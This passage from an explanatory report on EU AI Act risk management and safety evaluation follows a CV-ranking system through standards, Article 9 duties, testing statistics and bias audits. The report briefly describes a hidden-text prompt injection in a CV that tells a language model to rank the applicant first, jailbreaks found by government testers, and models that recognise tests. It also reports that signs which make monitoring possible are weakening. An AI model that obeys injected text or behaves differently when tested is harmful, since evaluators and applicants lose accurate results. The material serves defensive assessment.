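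A provider that follows a cited standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers, but not the rest of the Act. Following EN 18286 does not prove that the CV system is accurate or that its remaining risk is acceptable. A separate standard on risk management, prEN 18228, is still a draft.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, also describes a management system for AI, but for a different purpose. Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI can adopt it voluntarily, so both the provider and the employer could use it. The organisation sets its own AI objectives, assesses the risks and effects of its systems, and chooses controls, which it must justify. An outside certifier can then certify that the management system meets the standard.

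EN 18286 is for providers and is based on the law. The October 2025 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), treats quality as meeting all the Act's requirements for providers. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives no presumption of compliance with Article 17, though a company that has one can probably reuse much of the work behind it. The draft includes a table matching its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001. It also lets companies add the new requirements to an existing quality system, such as one for medical devices, instead of running a separate one.

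### Checks before and after release

For most Annex III uses, including hiring, the provider does its own conformity assessment, so no outsider has to examine the CV system before employers use it. The provider checks its quality management system against Article 17, examines the technical documentation and confirms that the AI system meets the Act's requirements. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the AI system.

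Biometric systems may need an outside assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved for this work. Providers can assess these systems themselves only if they have fully applied the relevant harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. AI in a regulated product generally goes through that product's existing assessment procedure. For medical devices, BSI (2026), a certification company that sells such services, lists checks of the quality management system, the technical documentation, and the AI models and datasets.

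Recital 125 of the Act explains that outside assessment was limited because certifiers' experience was mainly in product safety, while other high-risk AI poses different kinds of risk. This is a practical reason for starting with self-assessment, but it doesn't show that providers assess themselves well. The Commission can extend outside assessment to other Annex III uses by delegated act.

After release, national market surveillance authorities can order a provider to correct a system, withdraw it from sale or recall it. Article 99 sets a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching the main duties on providers and deployers. The maximum for giving authorities false or misleading information is €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, again whichever is higher. For small firms, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts.

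These powers can encourage honest self-assessment only if providers expect to be inspected. The European Union (2026) gave the slow creation of national governance and conformity assessment frameworks as one reason for amending the Act. Nobody can yet judge how often authorities will inspect Annex III systems, because the duties have not started.

### What documents show, and what needs access

Documents are the best evidence of how an organisation makes decisions. An inspector can use them to see who owned the CV system, when someone last reviewed it, what the reviewer objected to and who accepted the risk anyway. If a company has years of validation reports but no record of changing or restricting a model, either its models were very good or its reviewers had little influence.

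An inspector cannot tell which from the reports alone. An inspector who can submit CVs to the system can learn more, even without seeing its code. They could enter the same CV twice, once with continuous employment and once with a gap, and compare the scores. Repeating this across many CVs would show whether the gap itself lowers the ranking. When a vendor will not give a bank full access to its code, the FDIC recommends a similar method called sensitivity analysis, in which testers change the inputs slightly and observe how the outputs change. Vought also tells federal agencies without access to the code, model or data to query the service, or to send the vendor test data and obtain the results, though the agency then has to trust that the vendor ran the test properly.

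An auditor who can only query a system may find a pattern in its outputs but be unable to explain it, while training data could show where the pattern came from. Under Article 74 of the EU AI Act, market surveillance authorities can examine a provider's documentation and datasets. They can demand source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other tests and audits have proved insufficient. What outside auditors can learn about frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, also depends on how much access they get.

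Even with complete access to the provider's software, an inspector could not tell how far down the ranking the recruiters read. To find out, the inspector would have to go to the employer, look at its records of which CVs the recruiters opened, and watch the recruiters work.

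## Identifying, estimating and judging the risks

Recruiters who stop partway down the ranking are one source of risk in the CV system. The provider has to identify this and other risks, estimate how large they are and decide which it can accept. Article 9(1) to (5) of the EU AI Act makes this a legal duty for high-risk systems, and a draft European standard describes how to do and record this work.

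### The steps in Article 9

Article 9(1) requires a risk management system that the provider documents and maintains. The analysis starts from the intended purpose. In the European Commission's edition of the article, the provider must identify and analyse the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights when customers use the system as intended. This is difficult when the stated purpose is vague, such as "Helps recruiters manage applications". A more specific statement, such as "Ranks applicants for office jobs, for recruiters who read from the top", helps an analyst see that recruiters may overlook low-ranked applicants.

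The provider then estimates and evaluates the risks from both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The Act defines such misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. It need not be malicious. For example, an employer might rank warehouse staff with a system designed for office jobs, or connect the system to software that automatically rejects everyone below a certain score.

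Some risks become visible only after release. Article 9(2)(c) therefore requires the provider to evaluate other risks revealed by post-market monitoring, the planned collection of data on a system in use. If several employers report that applicants with foreign diplomas never reach the interview stage, the provider has a new hazard to analyse, even if its original list was reasonable.

The provider must also adopt measures to deal with the risks, starting with design changes where technically feasible. Article 9(2)(d), read literally, ties these measures only to the risks of intended use, but Article 9(5) requires the provider to eliminate or reduce all the risks it identified and evaluated. A provider that analysed misuse and then did nothing about it would therefore have a weak defence.

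Under Article 9(4), the provider must consider how the Act's requirements for high-risk systems affect one another. For example, removing employment dates from the CV data might help people with career gaps but could make the ranking less accurate for jobs that need recent experience.

By the end of the process, both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The provider has to make both judgements because several small risks can fall on the same people. The system's penalty for a career gap might be tolerable alone, and so might its trouble with unusual page layouts, but a qualified applicant with both a gap and an unusually laid-out CV might have almost no chance of an interview.

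Article 9 does not specify what level of risk is acceptable or who decides. The duty falls on the provider, so the provider judges first, and a market surveillance authority may later disagree. The article also leaves unclear whether providers may consider cost. A company with enough money could "technically" remove a great deal of risk, for instance by collecting entirely new training data to reduce a small remaining difference. But Article 9(3) refers to risks that the provider can "reasonably" reduce, and Article 9(4) to an "appropriate balance" between measures. Providers will probably argue that these words let them consider cost, though authorities have some room under the text to reject that argument.

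### Risks outside the provider's reach

Article 9(3) covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through development, design or "adequate technical information". The CV system's tendency to penalise career gaps is clearly covered, because the provider can retrain the model. A manager's dislike of an applicant at the interview is not covered, because no change to the ranking software would affect it.

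It is harder to say whether Article 9 covers the risk that recruiters stop reading partway down the list. The provider does not employ the recruiters and cannot order them to continue, but it can tell the employer how many qualified people the system is likely to place below a given point, or design the screen to show recruiters a sample of low-ranked CVs. The risk therefore seems to fall within Article 9, at least as far as warnings and design could reduce it. Article 9(5) supports this reading by requiring providers to consider the training they can expect deployers to have and the setting in which deployers will probably use the system.

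The limit is reasonable because a software company cannot be responsible for every decision its customers make, and a duty to manage risks it cannot control would produce long documents without protecting people much. But a provider could abuse the limit by calling a serious hazard impossible to fix and leaving it out of the analysis. Providers would then have to do the least about the defects that were hardest to repair. A better reading is that a provider must investigate whether a design change or a warning would help, and record the answer, before it can treat a risk as outside its duty.

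### Finding the hazards

The AI Act contains no complete list of hazards for providers to check. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) broke Articles 9 to 15, which contain the main requirements for high-risk systems, into 87 separate obligations. Four raters with backgrounds in AI engineering and research then classified them. Only 27 of the obligations, or 31%, directly addressed a source of risk specific to AI. Another 40 concerned processes and 20 documents. All 18 obligations in Article 9 concerned processes, so the article requires providers to look for risks but doesn't specify which ones.

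The researchers derived 40 risk sources from the other articles and grouped them into data, the interaction between people and AI, and technical weaknesses, including cybersecurity. Several apply to the CV system. Its training data may contain a harmful bias, recruiters may trust the ranking too much, and the provider may reinforce an existing bias by retraining the model on hiring decisions that the ranking has influenced.

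Schnitzer and colleagues describe their list as a minimum. It does not explicitly include distribution shift, in which the data a system receives in use come to differ from the data it learned from, as they would after regional layoffs. The list also depends partly on the judgement of four raters, who all worked at the same institution and agreed least often about which obligations addressed an AI-specific risk. Lawyers might have drawn up a somewhat different list.

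Another way to look for hazards is to follow a CV through the software. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, divide AI-assisted recruitment into five stages, based on work with the software and compliance teams of a bank. Each stage suggests a different way in which a qualified person could lose out:

- Parsing extracts facts from a document. If the software misses a job because the CV has two columns, it can create a career gap that never existed.
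- Representation converts the text into lists of numbers. Details that matter to a human reader, such as the reason for a gap, can disappear here.
- Scoring compares the applicant with the job description, often by measuring how similar the two lists of numbers are. Someone who has spent three years caring for a parent may have less text that matches the advertisement, and so score lower even though nobody programmed a penalty.
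- Shortlisting puts the applicants in order, and a small difference in score can move a person past the point where recruiters stop.
- In the final decision, recruiters may follow the order without reading closely.

The search is harder if the provider built its product on another company's language model. Punzi and colleagues point out that the provider of the finished recruitment system is still responsible for compliance but may lack technical information that only the model's developer has. It might be unable to find out whether the training data favoured unbroken careers, and would then have to infer the pattern from how the system scores CVs.

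### What the draft standard takes from medical devices

CEN-CENELEC published the draft standard, prEN 18228, for comment as *AI Risk Management* (2026). It is written primarily for providers and covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but not risks to the provider itself, such as lawsuits or lost sales. It therefore fits the CV system better than the bank guidance does.

Much of the structure of prEN 18228 comes from ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, first published in 2000. A maker of infusion pumps that follows ISO 14971 writes a plan, analyses the risks, compares them with criteria it has already set, controls them and evaluates the risks that remain. It reviews the whole process before release and continues to collect information afterwards. prEN 18228 has clauses for each of these activities and takes its definition of a risk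 management file, the set of records the process produces, directly from ISO 14971.

In device companies, the plan sets out who is responsible for each activity, when reviews take place, how the company will check its controls and what criteria the risks must meet. The file contains the evidence that the company followed the plan. Under the draft AI standard, the file also contains the test plan, which connects the risk analysis to the testing duties in Article 9(6) to (8). An authority reading the file should be able to trace a hazard from its discovery to the decision to accept the remaining risk.

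Device makers describe each risk as a chain of events, because a hazard alone harms nobody. An air bubble in an infusion line becomes dangerous when it moves towards a patient's vein and nothing stops it. ISO 14971 suggests splitting the probability of harm into the probability that a hazardous situation arises and the probability that this situation then leads to harm. Multiplying the two gives the probability of harm. prEN 18228 calls the path from hazard to hazardous situation a risk scenario. It also notes that the probability of harm depends on people's exposure and their chance of avoiding or limiting the damage. An employer that let rejected applicants request a second reading would reduce the probability that a hazardous situation leads to harm, without changing the software.

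The CV system's entry for the career-gap hazard might look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The model has learned to treat a career gap as a weakness |
| Risk scenario | A qualified person with a gap applies, and the system ranks her low |
| Hazardous situation | Her CV is below the point where recruiters stop reading |
| Harm | She loses the chance of an interview, possibly through unlawful discrimination |
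| Estimate | The process wrongly rejects 22% of qualified applicants with a gap and 10% of other qualified applicants |
| Acceptability criterion | A difference of no more than 3 percentage points |
| Judgement | Not acceptable |

### Working out the figures

Each year, 1,000 qualified people with a career gap apply to the employer. At a wrongful rejection rate of 22%, 220 of them lose their chance of an interview. If the rate were 10%, as it is for other qualified applicants, 100 would lose it. The extra harm connected with the gap is therefore:

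1,000 × (0.22 − 0.10) = 120 wrongful rejections a year.

Before testing the system, the provider had set a limit of 3 percentage points on the difference between the two groups. For this employer, a 3-point difference would mean 30 extra wrongful rejections a year. The measured difference is 12 points, so the provider has to reduce the risk before release. If the rate for other applicants stayed at 10%, the rate for those with a gap would have to fall to 13% or less.

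Setting the limit first makes a bad result harder to explain away, as with a bank's written policy. A provider has many customers of different sizes, so a limit in percentage points is easier for it to use than a number of people. The employer also needs the number of people, because "120 a year" is easier to discuss with a board than "12 points".

The provider could meet this criterion by making the system worse for everyone else. If the error rate for other qualified applicants rose from 10% to 19%, the difference would fall to 3 points, but nobody with a gap would be better off. The provider therefore also needs a limit on the error rate itself. That limit would cover the 100 people with a gap whom the process would wrongly reject even if it treated both groups alike.

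The calculation doesn't show why these people have gaps in employment. Many will have left work to have children or because of illness, so a penalty for gaps could fall more heavily on women and disabled people. To check whether it does, the provider would need data on sex and disability, which EU data protection law restricts to varying degrees. The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act extended the legal basis for processing some personal data to detect bias, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

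### Who decides what is acceptable

Neither the Act nor the draft standard sets the 3-point limit. prEN 18228 requires providers to establish objective criteria for the acceptability of risk, but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". ISO 14971 does the same for device manufacturers. A competitor could set its limit at 15 points, find the same 12-point difference in identical software and judge the risk acceptable. An authority could challenge that limit, but it would have to explain why 15 points is too high without a number in the law to cite.

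A single numerical threshold for all high-risk systems would make little sense, because the same standard has to cover software as different as applicant ranking, credit checks and power grid control. Not all harms can be counted, and acceptable performance changes as technology improves. A threshold set in 2026 might be impossible for some products to meet and far too lenient for others.

The draft does restrict the choice in other ways. It calls for a policy on how the provider sets its criteria and includes guidance on the evidence behind them. It defines acceptable risk as the level of risk that people accept in a given context, based on "the current values of society". It also describes consultation as a useful way to consider different views when setting criteria, either with the people affected or with representatives such as advocacy groups and independent experts.

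For the CV system, a provider might consult job centres and organisations for parents returning to work. The draft's definition of a vulnerable group includes people in temporary difficulty, such as those who have lost a job, so some applicants with gaps in their CVs could qualify. Article 9(9) requires providers to consider whether the system is likely to harm such groups. Still, a company that wants to sell its software seems a poor choice to determine what society accepts, because it could consult widely and then choose the most convenient answer.

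The European Ombudsman wrote to the Commission about a complaint from the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, and noted that the standards organisations would have to make discretionary choices as well as technical ones. Because the draft leaves the levels open, individual providers will have to make many of those choices. Medical-device makers make similar choices, but outside bodies review many of their files before the devices are sold. The provider of a hiring system will usually assess its own files, so an employer should ask to see the criteria and the reasons for them before buying.

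### Status of the draft

The working group finished prEN 18228 in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before asking for public comments, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The enquiry, in which national standards bodies comment and vote, opened on 7 May 2026. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia (2026) lists a 12-week ballot from that date. The notice for *AI Risk Management* (2026), DIN's German edition of the draft, gives a later comment period for Germany, from 11 September to 11 November. CEN-CENELEC does not appear to have announced a result by early December.

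The iTeh Standards catalogue entry *AI Risk Management* gives 30 March 2027 as the publication date for prEN 18228. CEN and CENELEC may be able to save time by skipping the formal vote that normally follows an enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this as an exceptional measure for AI standards that receive a positive enquiry vote. If they skip the vote for prEN 18228, they will address the enquiry comments in the next version of the standard, so an objection to how the draft treats fundamental rights might not change the first edition.

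Providers that follow prEN 18228 will be presumed compliant only after the European Commission has reviewed and cited it. EN 18286, the quality management standard, became applicable about three months after its adoption on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. At the same pace, prEN 18228 could become applicable by mid-2027, about five months before the duties for hiring systems begin. A provider that starts looking for hazards only then will have little time to retrain a model.

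### Scoring harms to fundamental rights

ISO 14971 was designed mainly for physical injury. Doctors can usually agree that a broken hip is more severe than a bruise and less severe than death. The draft AI standard extends the definition of harm to include interference with fundamental rights, and defines interference as impairing the protection a right provides. This can happen even if the person affected suffers no loss and doesn't know what happened.

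This changes who the provider of the CV system has to count. The figure of 120 covers only people who lost the chance of an interview. But if marking people down for a career gap interferes with their right to equal treatment, the interference could affect all 4,000 applicants with a gap, including those who were interviewed anyway.

Some legal scholars reject the idea of measuring such harms. Gasiola and colleagues report their objection that putting a value on a fundamental right contradicts its nature as a boundary that companies and governments may not cross. Measurement is also difficult in practice, because a loss of privacy may leave no visible evidence, people affected by the same decision can experience it very differently, and there is no obvious unit. In its impact assessment for the AI Act, the Commission concluded that effects on fundamental rights could not be quantified, at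 least in money.

Gasiola and colleagues nevertheless argue that measurement and rights are compatible. Courts already measure interferences with rights when they decide whether a restriction is proportionate, meaning that its purpose justifies the burden it places on people. They also put a monetary value on some violations. In *Bindl v Commission*, an EU court awarded €400 to a man whose personal data the Commission had unlawfully transferred outside the EU. Where money is unsuitable, a provider could rank harms from low to very high without claiming to know exactly how far apart they are. Court decisions that one right outweighs another help inform this ranking.

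Governments use rough scales as well. Canada's federal agencies must complete a questionnaire before they automate a decision about people. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) describes it as having 51 questions on risk and 34 on ways to reduce it, and sorting projects into four levels with increasingly strict duties. A scale can be useful for assigning duties even if it doesn't measure harm precisely. Irigoyen and colleagues also caution that many current methods of assessing AI risk remain theoretical or specific to one field, and lack thorough testing in different organisations.

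A ranking becomes misleading when a provider does arithmetic with it. If severity and likelihood each run from 1 to 4 and the provider multiplies them, a very severe but rare harm scores 4 × 1 = 4, the same as a moderate harm that is somewhat more likely (2 × 2 = 4). Some researchers prefer severity scales that double at each step (1, 2, 4 and 8). On that scale the very severe harm scores 8 and the moderate one still scores 4, although only the provider's choice of labels has changed. Under a note to the definition of severity in prEN 18228, the measure need not be numerical.

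Weighing a harm against a benefit is more controversial than scoring the harm. Under ISO 14971, if a risk fails the criteria and the manufacturer cannot practicably reduce it further, the manufacturer may examine whether the medical benefits outweigh it. prEN 18228 has no separate clause for that step. The comparison is easier to defend in medicine because the patient who bears the risk usually also receives the benefit. When the CV system saves recruiters thousands of hours, the saved time benefits the employer and does not compensate the 120 rejected people, however many hours are saved.

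The draft also distinguishes absolute rights, such as the prohibition of torture, from qualified rights, which the law allows to be interfered with under certain conditions. Absolute rights allow no interference, so convenience cannot justify any level of risk to them. Even Gasiola and colleagues, who defend quantification, hold that harm to the recognised core of a right always outweighs the purpose of a system. The disagreement is therefore mainly about the many cases where a right is at stake but the law permits some limits on it.

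In that middle ground, it seems best to use numbers for what people can count and describe the rest in words. The provider of the CV system can count wrongful rejections in each group and set a limit for the difference. It can describe the severity of a lost job opportunity in words, and ask a lawyer whether the remaining difference is lawful. Under EU equality law, even a 3-point difference that met the provider's acceptability criterion could be illegal if it put women at a particular disadvantage and the employer could not justify the practice that caused it.

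### The deployer's fundamental rights impact assessment

The provider estimates risk for a typical customer, but the harm depends on what each employer does with the system. Article 27 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, therefore requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system from Annex III. The duty applies to public bodies and to private organisations that provide public services. It also applies to deployers that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt.

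The deployer describes the process in which it will use the system, how often and for how long, and which groups the system is likely to affect. It identifies the specific risks to those groups, using the provider's information. The assessment must also explain how people will oversee the system and what the deployer will do if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints. The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority and updates the assessment when the facts change. It can reuse earlier work in similar cases.

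A city council that bought the CV system could include facts in its assessment that the provider lacks. The council knows how far its recruiters read, whether they are short of time in the autumn hiring round, and how many local people have been out of work since a factory closed. It could use these facts to turn the provider's general error rate into an estimate of how many qualified residents would miss out on an interview.

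Article 27 is weaker than Article 9 in one respect, because the council has to describe the risks and its planned response but does not have to judge the residual risk acceptable before it starts using the system. It must notify the authority but does not need its approval. Practical guidance is also incomplete. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government list, shows that European technical reports on fundamental rights impact assessments and on a checklist for AI risks were still in development in July.

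A private retailer that bought the same CV system to hire office staff would generally have no duty under Article 27. It would probably need a data protection impact assessment, which EU law requires for high-risk uses of personal data, including some profiling by AI. That assessment also considers people's rights, but it starts from how the organisation processes their data. The retailer could describe the data in detail and still overlook that its recruiters stop reading halfway down the list.

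## What safety evaluations contribute and what a single evaluation cannot show

The error rates of 22% and 10% in the CV system's risk record come from a safety evaluation. Without them, the record would list a hazard and a 3-point limit, but the provider could not tell whether the system met that limit. Other entries in the record need other kinds of evaluation.

### Kinds of evaluation and the decisions they inform

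*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) divides checks on high-risk systems into two types. The first confirms that a procedure or safeguard exists, such as a log of the system's actions. The second tests how the system behaves under specified conditions, and only this type is a safety evaluation.

An accuracy test runs the system on cases with known answers and counts the mistakes, and a bias test compares the mistakes between groups. For the CV system, experienced recruiters would first have to decide which test applicants are qualified, so the error rate depends partly on their judgement. The provider compares the result with its acceptability criterion to decide whether to release or repair the system. The provider can also test calibration, meaning whether the system's stated confidence is justified. If the software gives 100 applicants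 each an 80% chance of being suitable, about 80 of them should be. If far fewer are, the employer should probably hide the percentages from recruiters.

Adversarial testing, or red teaming, looks for ways to make a system fail. A tester might add a line of white text to a CV, invisible to recruiters, that instructs a language model to put the applicant first. The results help the provider decide which safeguards to add before release. Testers at the AI Security Institute, a UK government body, needed minutes to find a general way around one model's safety rules, but several hours for a later-generation model. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* puts the improvement at roughly 40-fold, although every system tested could still be bypassed in some way.

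Capability tests measure what a model can do, including things its developer never intended. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on research on more than 30 of the most advanced systems, in areas that include cyber security, chemistry and biology. Developers can use such results to decide how tightly to restrict access to a model. The tests can also cause harm themselves. The AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after one incident, according to its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The provider of the CV system could run a much safer test, checking whether the model can still infer an applicant's career gap after the software removes employment dates. If it can, removing the dates is not enough to hide the gap.

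Trials with users test people and software together. The provider could give two groups of recruiters the same CVs, one group with the ranking and one without, and record how far they read and whom they choose. The results would help the provider design the screen and write the training. They would also help the employer decide whether to accept the ranking, because they show whether recruiters choose better with it. Such trials cost more than running software on stored CVs, and recruiters who know they are being watched may read more carefully than usual.

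### Testing under Article 9

Article 9(6) of the AI Act requires tests that help providers choose risk management measures. The tests must also ensure that a high-risk system performs consistently for its intended purpose and meets the Act's other requirements for such systems. These aims call for tests at different times. During development, the provider of the CV system could compare a version without employment dates with a version trained on new data, and keep the one that treats applicants with career gaps more fairly. The provider then needs a final test to confirm that the chosen version is good enough.

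If the provider picks the version that did best on one set of CVs, the final test should use different CVs. Part of that version's success may be luck, and a second test on the same CVs would benefit from the same luck. The Act defines testing data as data used for an "independent evaluation" to confirm the system's expected performance before sale or first use.

Article 9(8), in the amended text from Osborne Clarke, lets providers test at any suitable time during development but requires testing before sale or first use. Providers must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. A metric is the quantity the provider measures, such as the share of qualified applicants the process wrongly rejects. A threshold is the value the result must reach or stay below. Article 9(7) also allows tests in real-world conditions, under separate rules in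 Article 60.

The Act does not define "probabilistic", but a sensible reading is that providers must allow for chance. Suppose that, in a test with 1,000 CVs from each group, a repaired version of the CV system wrongly rejects 13% of qualified applicants with a gap and 10% of the others. The system appears to meet the 3-point limit exactly, but the 95% margin of error is about 2.8 points, so the true difference could be anywhere from near zero to nearly 6. With 10,000 CVs from each group, the margin would shrink to about 0.9 points. The provider should decide in advance whether only the measured difference must stay within 3 points, or the top of the margin as well.

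It also has to set the metric in advance, because a different metric can make a bad result look good. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an app that claims to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, with "99.8% accuracy". If 2 people in every 1,000 have a melanoma, software that always answers "no melanoma" is right 99.8% of the time but finds no melanomas. Similarly, a CV system that misjudged all 1,000 qualified applicants with a gap, and nobody else, would be 98% accurate across the employer's 50,000 applications.

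Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four choices that shape any such result: which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on and where to set the threshold. Each involves a judgement about whose errors matter. Plain accuracy, for instance, treats missing a melanoma and raising a false alarm over a harmless mole as equally bad. The Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" but does not specify a number. A European standard on accuracy and robustness is being prepared, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to describe procedures and leave most of these choices to providers.

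Under Articles 13 and 15, providers must state in the instructions for use which accuracy metrics they chose and what level of accuracy customers can expect. They must also describe performance for specific groups "when appropriate". An employer that finds only one overall figure in the instructions should ask how well the system performs for people with career gaps.

### How much a clean result proves

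Some failures are so rare that a test finds none. Suppose the provider feeds the software 1,000 CVs with a two-column layout, and the software reads every job on them correctly. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of getting no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

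The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 1,000 tests, the bound is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. Passing all 1,000 tests is therefore compatible with up to 3,000 failures in a million uses. If all 50,000 of the employer's applicants submitted two-column CVs, the software could misread up to 150 of them a year.

The true rate may be much lower than the bound, or zero. But the provider would need about 300,000 tests without a failure to show with the same confidence that the software misreads fewer than 1 in 100,000 such CVs.

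The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If the provider made its 1,000 CVs by changing the names on 50 templates, all the copies of a template might succeed or fail together. In that case it has in effect run only 50 tests, and the bound is about 6%. Similarly, a provider that finds one failure, fixes it and reruns the same 1,000 CVs will probably get a clean result, but it will have learned little about whether other CVs trigger the same kind of failure.

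Even a large independent sample supports the bound only for cases like those in the sample. A test on CVs in English doesn't establish a bound on the failure rate for CVs in Polish. The formula also doesn't apply to deliberate attacks, because attackers look for an input that works and then repeat it.

### A hospital with different patients

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. By 2021, hundreds of US hospitals had a model from the medical records company Epic that scored each patient's risk of developing sepsis. Epic had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. This common measure of performance is the chance that the model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it, so guessing would achieve 0.5.

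*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports how the model performed on the records of 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model's area under the ROC curve, a measure of how well it separates stays with sepsis from those without, was only 0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the alert threshold used in the study, the model missed 67% of the sepsis cases (1,709), even though it would have raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only about one in eight of the stays with an alert involved sepsis.

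Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to the hospital, as it expected customers to do before use. The definition of sepsis also affected the comparison, so the study doesn't show that different patients caused the whole drop. In 2022 the news site STAT reported that Epic was adopting a more common definition and recommending that hospitals train the model on their own data first. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, later found that the original model did much worse when they counted only its predictions from before patients met the sepsis criteria, which are the predictions doctors need most.

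The Michigan study's findings about Epic's product are now mainly of historical interest, but any customer's patients or applicants may differ from those in the vendor's test. Before relying on the provider's figures, the employer in the CV example could run the system on past applications, have recruiters read a random sample from the whole ranking, and compare the results with those figures.

### Performance over time

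A model can also become less accurate in the place where it once worked well. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, trained four common types of model on 32 datasets from healthcare, transport, finance and weather, and measured their errors on later data without retraining them. Performance declined with time in 91% of cases. Some models became worse gradually, while others worked well for a long time before failing suddenly, and models trained on the same data could degrade in different ways.

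The 91% figure measures how often performance fell, not how much harm followed, and the study did not cover large language models. A provider that rents a language model from another company also faces the risk that the company may change it. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 on the same questions. Accuracy at distinguishing prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%. The June version was less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step, so it may not have lost the underlying ability, but the effect on a company whose product depended on the old behaviour would have been much the same.

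Neither study supports a fixed expiry date for test results. If some models decline slowly and others suddenly, a yearly test will be unnecessary for some and much too late for others. Monitoring models in use can show when a new test is needed.

### The people who use the system

*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) tested language models with and without users. The researchers gave 1,298 people short medical scenarios and asked them to name a likely condition and choose what to do, such as calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each person to one of three language models or to a control group that could use any other source, such as a search engine.

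The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when researchers gave them the scenarios directly. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. Users often left out important details and sometimes ignored a correct suggestion. Newer models may be better at asking for missing information, so the measured gap is probably out of date. The study is still good evidence that a model's score when tested alone can badly overstate how well people will do with it.

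This matters for human oversight, which many programmes rely on as a control. Buscemi and colleagues list seven ways to check the AI Act's requirements on oversight, and all seven check whether a procedure or feature exists. An assessor could confirm that the CV system has a button for overriding the ranking without learning that no recruiter has ever pressed it. To learn that, the assessor would need a trial with users or records from real use.

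### Models that recognise a test

Language models sometimes write in their reasoning that a situation looks like a test. This suspicion makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, though it does not prove that the model behaves differently. More tests of the same kind would not help, since the 3/n bound assumes that the system treats test cases like real ones. Monitoring in use could reveal a difference in behaviour, but the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports signs from pre-release tests that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. An older statistical program that scores CVs cannot recognise a test, but a provider that uses a language model instead should make test applications as hard as possible to distinguish from real ones.

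### New York City's yearly bias audit

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an evaluation but not a risk management programme around it. The law prohibits employers and employment agencies from using an automated employment decision tool in the city without a bias audit and certain notices, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*. The department began enforcing it on 5 July 2023.

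An independent auditor must examine the tool within the year before its use. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates in the city that it uses the tool. The notice must explain how to request another selection process, though the employer need not offer one unless another law requires it. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1,500 per violation per day.

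The main number in each audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 100 men and 100 women applying for a job. If the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 50% and 40%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. US enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. For tools that only give scores, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median.

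Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, and auditors only have to compare groups by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of these. An audit could therefore miss the CV system's penalty for career gaps unless it strongly affected one of those groups. Even an audit of career gaps might not identify a problem. Among qualified applicants, 78% of those with a gap and 90% of the others avoid wrongful rejection, which gives a ratio of 0.78/0.90 = 0.87. The system would pass the four-fifths rule, although the 12-point difference exceeds the provider's own 3-point limit.

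The median is also a poor measure of a ranking that recruiters read from the top. Two groups could be equally likely to score above the median even if one of them hardly appears among the first few hundred names.

### What researchers found

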